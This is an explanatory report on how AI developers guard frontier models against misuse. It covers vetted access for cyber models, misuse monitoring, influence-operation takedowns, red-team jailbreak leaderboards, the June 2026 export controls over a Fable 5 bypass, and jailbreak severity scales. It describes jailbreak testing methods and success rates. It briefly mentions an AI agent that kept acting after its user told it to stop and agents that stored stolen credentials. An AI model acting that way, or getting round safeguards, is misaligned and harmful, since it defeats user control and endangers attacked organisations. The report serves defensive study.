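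Taking the maximum is cautious, but it restricts uses unrelated to the danger. Fable 5 is close to the frontier of capability, so it would belong in Tier 3 however good its filters were. A historian would then need to belong to a vetted organisation to get its help with an archive. Anthropic split its model into Fable and Mythos to avoid this result. Toh and Jain accept that their scheme would concentrate capability in fewer hands, and that some developers abroad would publish powerful models anyway. A partial agreement would not cover models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

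### What has been tested

Neither academic proposal includes an experiment. Wybitul calls the expert-module design theoretical and notes that gradient routing has so far shown promise only in smaller models. Toh and Jain's equations express the principle that access should narrow as risk grows. They don't include values for any real system, so nobody can yet use them to decide whether a model belongs in Tier 2 or Tier 3.

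People are using the commercial programmes, and there is good evidence that approved users get more help. OpenAI's completion rates show this directly, and the Firefox and Linux results show that the help is useful. There is much less evidence that the checks keep attackers out. OpenAI's announcements don't include the number of applicants it rejected, approved accounts it later caught misusing a model, or honest people who failed the check. In the worked example, whether verification justifies looser filters depends on these numbers.

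OpenAI could measure some of them without revealing anything useful to attackers. It could hire testers to apply with false credentials, as Anthropic paid people to attack its classifiers, and publish the share who were approved. To estimate how often it rejects legitimate applicants, it could recheck a random sample of rejected applications by hand.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

A verified account is a better target for thieves than an ordinary one because it has looser filters. OpenAI relies mainly on security keys to protect individuals' accounts. Its account protection also disables passwords and emailed sign-in codes, which are what attackers usually trick people into giving away. This makes remote theft much harder, but users who lose their keys and recovery codes may permanently lose their accounts.

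A key can't stop the owner from lending out the account or passing on the model's answers. Restrictions on internet addresses help a little, since a borrower would have to connect through the company's network. The ban on resale gives OpenAI grounds to close a shared account, but only if OpenAI notices the sharing.

Insiders are a harder problem because a security professional who turns to crime may have passed every check honestly. The usual reply is that verification still lets investigators connect the activity to a named person, which may deter some people. An expert with bad intentions gains a great deal from a model like GPT-6 Cyber, which found hundreds of kernel flaws that years of expert inspection had missed. The argument that experienced penetration testers gain little from a model was more persuasive for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

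Even honest users can cause harm if the model goes further than they intended. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. Identity checks do not address misalignment. OpenAI encourages customers to run these models in isolated environments and to have an automated reviewer check risky actions before the model takes them. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the newest model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set.

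### Who gets left out

Vetting favours large organisations, which have business registrations, security departments and staff to fill in the forms. In August, OpenAI said Blue and Red were both available to approved individuals and organisations. By November, individuals could apply only for Blue, though a few had Red as an exception. Individual applicants also need a paid plan and a security key. Blue doesn't reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest general-purpose models, so most independent researchers have to choose between an older model that helps and a newer one that may refuse. OpenAI is working on extending Blue to Astra, and Shao reports that some individual researchers have joined early testing.

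Small security firms face a different obstacle, because the onboarding guide restricts Daybreak to internal work and rules out "externally offered security services". A two-person company that tests its clients' systems would therefore seem to need a place in OpenAI's separate partner programme, whose members include Accenture, IBM and Cisco.

*Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) raises a similar concern about open-source software. Large companies can afford to get vetted, but they depend on code that volunteers maintain without a security budget. If the best tools go only to the companies, the volunteers receive a stream of automated bug reports without equivalent help to deal with them. The repair backlog that VulnCheck found in Anthropic's ledger suggests this is already happening.

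OpenAI has responded in three ways. By April it had offered free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects. In August, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) presented the partner programme as a way to protect organisations that can't run such models themselves. The partner keeps the access and uses the model on the customer's behalf. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. These measures could help a hospital or a water company a lot, but they are less useful to an independent researcher who wants to examine a product without waiting for a customer or sponsor.

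Researchers abroad may face a further barrier if governments help to decide who qualifies, as the US government might in Anthropic's biology programme.

How much this exclusion achieves depends on how long the restricted model stays ahead. O'Shei sees gated access as a way to gain time before equivalent models become widely available. Less than six months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5, the downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably in AISI's hacking tests, so denying an independent defender access to Mythos 5 now does little to hinder attackers. The case for restricting GPT-6 Cyber is stronger as long as no open-weight model matches it, but it will weaken once one does.

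### Anonymity and private gatekeepers

Some security researchers work under pseudonyms, for example because they investigate governments or criminal groups that might retaliate. To join a programme that requires an identity document, they must trust the developer, and any company it uses for checks, to keep their names confidential. Users of the permissive models may also have less data privacy, since OpenAI has warned that it may limit the use of these models under agreements not to retain customers' data.

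Wybitul's proposal to leave verification to outside companies could preserve more of a researcher's anonymity if those companies told the developer only that the user qualifies. But the researcher would still have to trust the verifier, and investigators would find it harder to connect misuse to a person. If most tasks require no verification, only people who want restricted help lose anonymity, though that may be the help a pseudonymous researcher needs.

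Private companies also decide who counts as a defender. OpenAI wrote in April that it shouldn't "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it promised objective criteria and more automated decisions. Some of its criteria, such as age and identity, are objective, but others leave plenty of room for discretion, including the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". OpenAI also has a commercial interest in these decisions. Shao reports that the company sees cybersecurity as an important way to increase sales to large companies. OpenAI says that buying its products doesn't guarantee access, but outsiders can't tell whether big customers get approved more easily.

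Toh and Jain would give much of the responsibility to public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes. These bodies would have no products to sell, and courts or legislatures could hold them to account. But they might be slow, and a government can have its own reasons for favouring some applicants. Developers also know more about how people use their models, so a public body would probably depend on them for much of its evidence.

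An independent appeals process would be a smaller change. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person says they had approved access for more than a month, then lost it through a fault that OpenAI confirmed. When they tried to verify again, the system found them ineligible, and they report that support staff said they could not change the result. If the check was wrong, an honest defender in that position could not get it corrected through support. Users in another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, report similar losses, in one case a day after approval. These are a few unverified complaints and can't show how common the problem is.

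## Detecting misuse after access is granted

Because vetting can't rule out stolen accounts or dishonest insiders, a developer that grants access also has to monitor how people use the model. The classifiers around a model mostly assess one exchange at a time, while monitoring compares requests across accounts and over days or weeks to find patterns.

Some misuse is visible only when its steps are examined together. Anthropic's help page *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples, because each step may resemble ordinary work. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Harm can also occur without the user intending it.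 OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions the risk of an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop.

Monitoring also makes repeated attempts riskier for an attacker. Someone with a 5% chance of getting past a classifier on each attempt will probably succeed if they can keep trying, but has only about a 23% chance if the developer suspends the account after five blocked requests. The attacker can open another account, which is one reason to look for links between accounts.

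Several weak warning signs can together be strong evidence of misuse. Suppose that 1 account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that a certain sign is ten times as common among attackers as among other users. An account showing that sign has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of belonging to an attacker. If it shows four such signs, and they are independent, the chance is about 1 in 2. For a penetration tester, the signs aren't independent, because the job produces all four. Monitoring for patterns therefore tends to flag the same people that filters wrongly block, unless the reviewer can see that the account holder has passed an identity check.

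### From a flag to a changed safeguard

Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its "covered models" (Fable, Mythos and later models of similar ability) for 30 days so that automated systems can analyse them together. By default, none of its staff can read the stored conversations. When a system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do.

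Human review is slow and intrusive, but it matters most when the evidence is a pattern of warning signs. In the example above, automatically banning every account with four warning signs would remove about as many honest users as attackers. A reviewer who reads the conversations can often tell them apart.

If the reviewer confirms misuse, the developer can restrict the account instead of banning it. Anthropic, for example, has described building an option to switch off a single tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. Developers usually respond to organised campaigns with bans, but the group behind the banned accounts can continue to operate. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after the company had disrupted it once.

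The developer may then warn the authorities, other companies or the public. This is usually voluntary, but the law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material. The company keeps flagged images for manual review, even for customers whose data it otherwise deletes immediately.

Finally, the developer can change the safeguard that failed. With a classifier like Anthropic's, it can add the newly discovered misuse to the written constitution and retrain the classifier. Unlike a ban, this can protect against other attackers who try something similar.

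### The October 2026 influence campaigns

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one apparently based in Russia and the other in Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes how both groups spread political messages through people and organisations that only seemed independent.

The Russian group worked in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the group ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, through an invented person. The centre recruited local staff who apparently did not know they were working for Russians and who wrote much of its published material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some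 of these fabrications spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials had to deny them.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for an unknown superior. A filter would have little reason to block a request to tidy up a progress report, but together the reports described the campaign from the inside. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that using AI as a shortcut had helped to get the operators caught.

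In one of these reports, the operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 on a six-level scale of how far influence campaigns spread, the highest rating it had given any campaign it had disrupted.

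That rating deserves some caution because the press coverage supports only the claim that the event happened. The account of who caused it comes from people reporting their successes to a superior, and OpenAI warns that these people also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

The Iranian group used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and pitch them to editors under the names of seven fake journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets, including one with almost 2 million Facebook followers. The group's social media comments drew little attention. OpenAI thought the work looked like a campaign for hire, but couldn't identify who was behind it.

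By the time of the announcement, the Iranian articles had been appearing for about 15 months. Banning the accounts didn't retract the articles. NPR found one fake journalist's posts still online at Daily Kos, an American news site with an open community section, while another outlet, Middle East Monitor, had taken down its fake authors' pages. OpenAI also couldn't close the Social Research Center or withdraw the forged documents already in circulation. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in Russia, but the operators had already got around that restriction, so they may well manage to open new accounts.

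The ban itself probably did little to hinder the Russian group, since AI-generated fakes were a minority of its work. Linvill thought the Iranians had gained more from ChatGPT, because it helped them write prose authentic enough for real outlets to publish. In both cases, exposing the operations seems to have helped more than the ban. OpenAI gave information to the authorities, and editors and readers could now check the false names.

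### What one provider can't see

The October investigation depended on the operators doing so much of their work with one company. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it was increasingly disrupting groups that used several AI models. The returning influence operation had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video generator. OpenAI would then see a request for a scene description and the video company a request for a short film, but neither would see the whole campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds that such groups also rely on websites and social media accounts, where an AI company has no special access.

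An intruder using a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro leaves no record with Moonshot, so detection falls to whoever runs the network under attack. The Russian operators could also have written their progress reports with a modest open-weight model, and after October they have good reason to.

Legitimate customers such as banks, hospitals and law firms often buy AI services under zero data retention, which means the provider discards each request after analysing it. The provider can still run a classifier on individual requests, but it cannot compare them with earlier ones.

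### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it ended zero data retention for its covered models and required the 30-day storage described above. Many regulated companies found the models difficult to use on those terms. Lawyers, for example, may have to protect privileged documents even from carefully chosen outsiders.

In September, Anthropic announced a compromise it worked out with more than 100 customers. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a company can store its conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for stolen login details and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. The systems send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate.

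Each flag produces a "Safety Case", which customers can feed into their existing security software. Pogorelec reports that the Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, so an investigator has to look up the conversation in the customer's own storage. The monitoring software still has to read the conversations, but the privacy promise is that no person at Anthropic or the cloud provider can, that neither company keeps a copy after the transfer, and that nobody trains models or classifiers on the data.

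OpenAI previewed a rival system, Private Safety Processing, in August. The main difference is in who learns about a problem:

| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where conversations are stored | With Anthropic, or with Amazon or Google when customers use the model through their cloud services | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | On infrastructure the customer controls; OpenAI is also developing storage on its own servers under the customer's keys |
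| Whether the developer's staff can read them | A few approved reviewers can, for example after a flag | No, if the customer opts for fully automated review | No, unless the customer shares them |
| Who receives the flag | Anthropic | The customer | The customer gets the full alert; OpenAI gets its category and severity |

Sending flags to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A bank whose employee's login has been stolen, or whose AI agent has broken into an internal database, wants to know and can judge the evidence better than Anthropic could. It works badly if the customer is responsible for the misuse or doesn't want to admit to it. OpenAI's signal is crude, but it lets OpenAI suspend such a customer. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe an equivalent signal that Anthropic would receive. Anthropic can restrict who qualifies for the arrangement, but that again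 relies on vetting.

The customer also takes on work that Anthropic used to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue itself. A large bank already has a team for this, but a smaller company may let alerts pile up. Because Anthropic can't read the flagged conversations or train on them, it also loses much of the data it would need to improve its classifiers.

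Anthropic has partly delivered what it promised. It aimed for broad availability in the autumn, and Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported the start of a public beta on November 24. Eligible customers could use the beta directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, but the Microsoft Foundry support that Anthropic had also announced in September was not yet available.

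Until its new misuse-detection system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. In the same announcement, it argued that checking each interaction separately and then discarding the data was "not sufficient". It had therefore accepted a gap it considered dangerous for those customers' use over some months. That may have been a reasonable risk to take with well-known companies, but Anthropic hasn't published figures on how much misuse the new system catches, so customers can't yet tell how well it closes the gap.

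### Sharing warnings between companies

When an attacker divides work among several providers, the providers could in principle put the pieces back together. The main arrangement for doing so is a voluntary agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and which Amazon and Meta joined a year later. All its members had signed by March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that they may share:

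- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including details of who might be responsible.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons or advanced hacking.

Only members could receive the information at that stage. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the arrangement to draw up guidance and test data for dual-use requests in biology and cybersecurity. It planned to run a trial with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers, and to set up secure channels to governments where needed.

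The update doesn't say how many warnings were sent, or how many accounts were closed or attacks stopped as a result. It is good evidence that rivals can exchange sensitive material, but it doesn't show whether they do so fast enough to catch someone moving from one provider to another. The agreement may also not cover much of the misuse that monitoring finds. Its scope is deliberately narrow and emphasizes weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so a campaign of planted news articles doesn't clearly fit. OpenAI responded to the October campaigns by informing the authorities and publishing a report, which reached every other provider but also revealed to the operators what OpenAI knew.

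Competition law is one reason for the narrow scope. It generally forbids rivals to fix prices or divide up customers, and an agreement to turn away the same customers could look like a boycott. A shared blacklist of accounts could therefore raise many antitrust problems, unlike a description of a new jailbreak, which raises few. The Forum says its members' lawyers helped set the scope and that its procedures protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust rules, but it doesn't publish the procedures.

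Neither announcement discusses privacy law, although names, payment details and conversations are often personal data that a company can't freely pass to a competitor. A provider can more easily share a technical description of an attack if it removes the personal details. The description helps others recognise the method, but not necessarily the person using it.

Companies may also hesitate to share a voluntary warning if it could create a legal duty to report. At a workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished continuous sharing, meant to help companies learn from each other, from formal notices to a regulator after an incident. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) advises against designing continuous sharing so that it accidentally triggers formal notices, and says the Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting.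 This probably encourages companies to speak frankly to each other, but it also means a regulator can't count on hearing what they say.

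## Testing safeguards and rating their failures

Monitoring usually catches an attacker only after other safeguards have failed. Developers, governments and independent researchers try to find those failures sooner by attacking models, a practice called red-teaming. A red team can measure what share of its attacks the safeguards block, how much time or money it needs to get past them, and how dangerous the model's output is once it does.

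A good result on one measure can hide a bad result on another. One model might block 99% of attacks but, in the remaining 1%, explain how to exploit a previously unknown flaw. Another might block only 80% but reveal just textbook information. The first model is more dangerous, despite its better block rate.

Block rates also depend heavily on which attacks the testers choose. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, tests each system with and without publicly known jailbreaks and reports the difference as a "Resilience Gap". A model that gives safe answers 95% of the time normally and 70% of the time under attack has a gap of 25 percentage points. A model that is unsafe even without jailbreaks can have a small gap, so the gap means little without the starting rate.

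Testing cannot show that a model is unbreakable. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible adversarial prompt. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published the proof in June 2026. It does not establish how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find. If finding one takes months of expert work, the safeguard may be good enough for most purposes, which is a reason to measure the effort a jailbreak takes as well as block rates.

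### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, estimated that effort in dollars. The group ran the same attacks against four companies' flagship models, finishing in mid-July 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*).

The researchers prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technical requests for information with little legitimate use, and the other half were openly malicious. They then built 1,500 attacks, mostly from publicly known components. They generated 1,000 by combining components at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

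Trying every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the researchers tested in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests in a field. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one field.

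| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

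About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-designed ones. The dollar figures assume random search, so an expert would probably pay less. They also assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting a criminal's costs. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds that for cyberattacks alone, the cost of breaking Grok fell to $24.

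The zeros for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 are encouraging but limited. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks would. The test also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be particularly effective against well-defended models. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that by August 3 someone had used a universal jailbreak to get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

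Grading errors are unlikely to explain the gap between the models. FAR.AI used three automated graders to check whether each answer complied with the request, stayed relevant and contained enough harmful detail. Its staff also labelled 600 answers by hand, and the graders' results matched theirs 89% of the time. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe answers and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, so the counts in the table are more likely to be too low than too high.

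The leaderboard is less informative about danger, because Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct or how much uplift they gave. It also doesn't count refusals of legitimate requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. This matters for Fable 5, which still blocked nearly all biology questions in mid-July. But FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's older model, Opus 4.8, which had a much narrower biology filter, so a developer can evidently protect a model from these attacks without blocking a whole subject.

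Newer models aren't always safer. Grok 4.5 eliminated the ten biological jailbreaks that the expert had found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in the other four fields. FAR.AI attributes the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences and argues that other companies could copy the published methods. Until they do, an attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can go to a model with weaker safeguards, if that model is capable enough to help.

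### Results since July

All four companies have released or announced newer models since the test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a security company, covers several of them. It reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt obtains help with a weapon:

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
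| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Neon. Google's model is again easier to break than OpenAI's, but the results can't show whether Google has improved since July, because one successful attempt is much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak and Gray Swan uses different attacks. In Gray Swan's public red-teaming contest in late November, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, so safeguards still vary greatly between models.

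Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the first. A model therefore can't get a top score by refusing everything. However, the first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so it leaves out most requests on which reasonable policies differ, such as developing an exploit for an authorised test.

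Recent published results from government testers measure what models can do more than how well their safeguards hold. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the institute's hardest simulated network. These results show how much harm a failed safeguard could allow.

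The safeguard results that governments have reported also vary by developer. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing in the British tests, while American testers reportedly thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards. The US government still restricted Fable 5 three days after its release.

### The June 2026 export controls

On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to the Amazon researchers' report on bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had released both models on June 9. The order required Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic says the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

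#### The government's reasons

According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, officials saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic addressed the problem. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix it and return Fable to general release.

Sources disagree about whether the government needed an order to get a fix. *Fable 5 is back* (2026), a blog post, cites a Tom's Hardware article whose headline reports Sacks's claim that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the controls. In its own account, Anthropic says it moved quickly and doesn't mention a refusal. If Sacks was right, the government had a better case for forcing the company to act, but export controls were still a poor fit because the order, taken literally, would have left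 the bypass available to any American who wanted to misuse it.

#### Did the bypass give any uplift?

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave no uplift because, in its tests, weaker models could reproduce the results in the Amazon report. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small models, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5 normally blocked as part of its safety margin.

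These tests are good evidence that the answers in the Amazon report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself, which might have produced something worse in response to other requests. An official who feared this could accept all of Anthropic's results and still want the bypass closed. Anthropic replies that many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June.

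Outside experts have mostly described the finding as limited. Resilient Cyber says that Anthropic's comparison with other models complicated the government's case. It also mentions Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme and had reviewed parts of the Amazon report, and appears to present her as sharing Anthropic's reading. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who often criticise developers for playing down jailbreaks, call this one "an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak".

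Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and found them "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, CAISI approved of the same safeguards that the export order had treated as inadequate. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing CAISI's opinion as favourable.

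#### How the controls ended

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company about "significant progress" in their negotiations. Mythos came back before Fable even though it has fewer safeguards. Its users were organisations the government could approve, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

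The new classifier's block rate of over 99% applies only to the technique in the report and doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop a different one. Anthropic said that in the few cases the classifier missed, the answers weren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

The repair caused more false positives for legitimate users. The Resilient Cyber essay describes a similar problem that arose during its research. When Fable 5 was asked for recent literature on jailbreaks, the safeguards sent the request to Opus 4.8. If the bypass really gave attackers nothing, the repair made the model less useful and improved safety only by protecting against whatever else the bypass might have unlocked.

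Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". The two sides still had not agreed on how to judge the severity of future jailbreaks.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

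In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for making that decision, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale borrows its general idea from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What lowers the score | What raises the score |
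|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools or models can do the same | The output is expert-level or greatly speeds up experts' work |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack it works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
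| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak could give professional hackers valuable help but take so much skill in prompting that few of them could use it. It would then score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

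The scores add up to one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

Reviewers may raise the calculated level but may not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak had revealed one devastating flaw in widely used software, if the developer couldn't fix the problem soon, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with others. The scale allows this judgement because a fixed formula will sometimes miss such dangers. It forbids lowering the level so that a developer can't calculate a severe score and then find reasons to ignore it.

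Under the zero rule, the level of the scale's Log4Shell example drops to zero as the baseline moves. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the jailbroken model provides no capability gain, even though it does exactly what it did in 2021. An old rating may therefore badly overstate the present danger, so a CJS level needs a date.

The Amazon finding would probably score CJS-0 on the scale, because Anthropic's tests suggest no capability gain. The government would give it a higher score if it thought the bypass could also reveal flaws that other models miss. The scale would have helped the two sides see where they disagreed, but they would still have had to test the bypass on harder problems to settle the disagreement.

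### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Ferreira (2026) says the system is similar to CVSS and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of the axes in Anthropic's draft.

The clearest change is that the proposal now comes from the Forum. Anthropic had named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners in its draft, and the Forum also includes Meta and OpenAI. A scale from the Forum therefore has a better chance of becoming a common standard than one associated mainly with Anthropic, although membership doesn't commit a company to publishing its scores.

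Some important developers don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists six members for June 2026, and neither SpaceXAI nor Moonshot is among them. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 was the easiest model to break in FAR.AI's test. If the Forum's members rate and fix their jailbreaks while other companies leave theirs open, attackers can still use the other companies' models.

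### Problems with rating jailbreaks

#### Whether raters would agree

A rating is useful as a common language only if different people give the same jailbreak roughly the same score. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Timm and colleagues obtained a kappa of 0.80 when two members of FAR.AI's red team independently labelled the same answers. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. For example, if two people each label a random half of the same answers "jailbroken", they will agree about half the time. Against that baseline, 90% agreement gives a kappa of (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

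That is good agreement, but the task was much easier than CJS rating. FAR.AI's labellers worked for the same organisation, had practised on shared examples and had only two labels. A CJS rater has to compare the jailbreak with all existing tools, guess how many kinds of attack it would work for and judge how easily others could find it. Raters at different companies may also know about different tools. Even Linder and colleagues' experts, who scored only single requests, sometimes disagreed about complexity.

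The Forum could test this cheaply by giving the same 30 jailbreaks to raters from several companies, a government institute and a university. If their ratings often differed by a whole level, the scale would be too vague to use for deciding when a government should step in, since each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the last.

#### Whether a developer may grade its own failures

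A developer knows its model best and can reproduce a jailbreak quickly, so it makes sense for the developer to score the jailbreak first. But it also has reasons to score it low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testers, so admitting to a serious jailbreak harms their reputation. The CJS rule against lowering a calculated level doesn't solve this, because a developer that controls the four axis scores can keep the calculated level itself low.

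Resilient Cyber argues that the scale should move to an organisation with wider membership, such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards. OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The essay's author is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in its success, but the argument would apply to any independent organisation. The Forum's version involves more companies than Anthropic's draft, but all of them sell models that the scale would rate.

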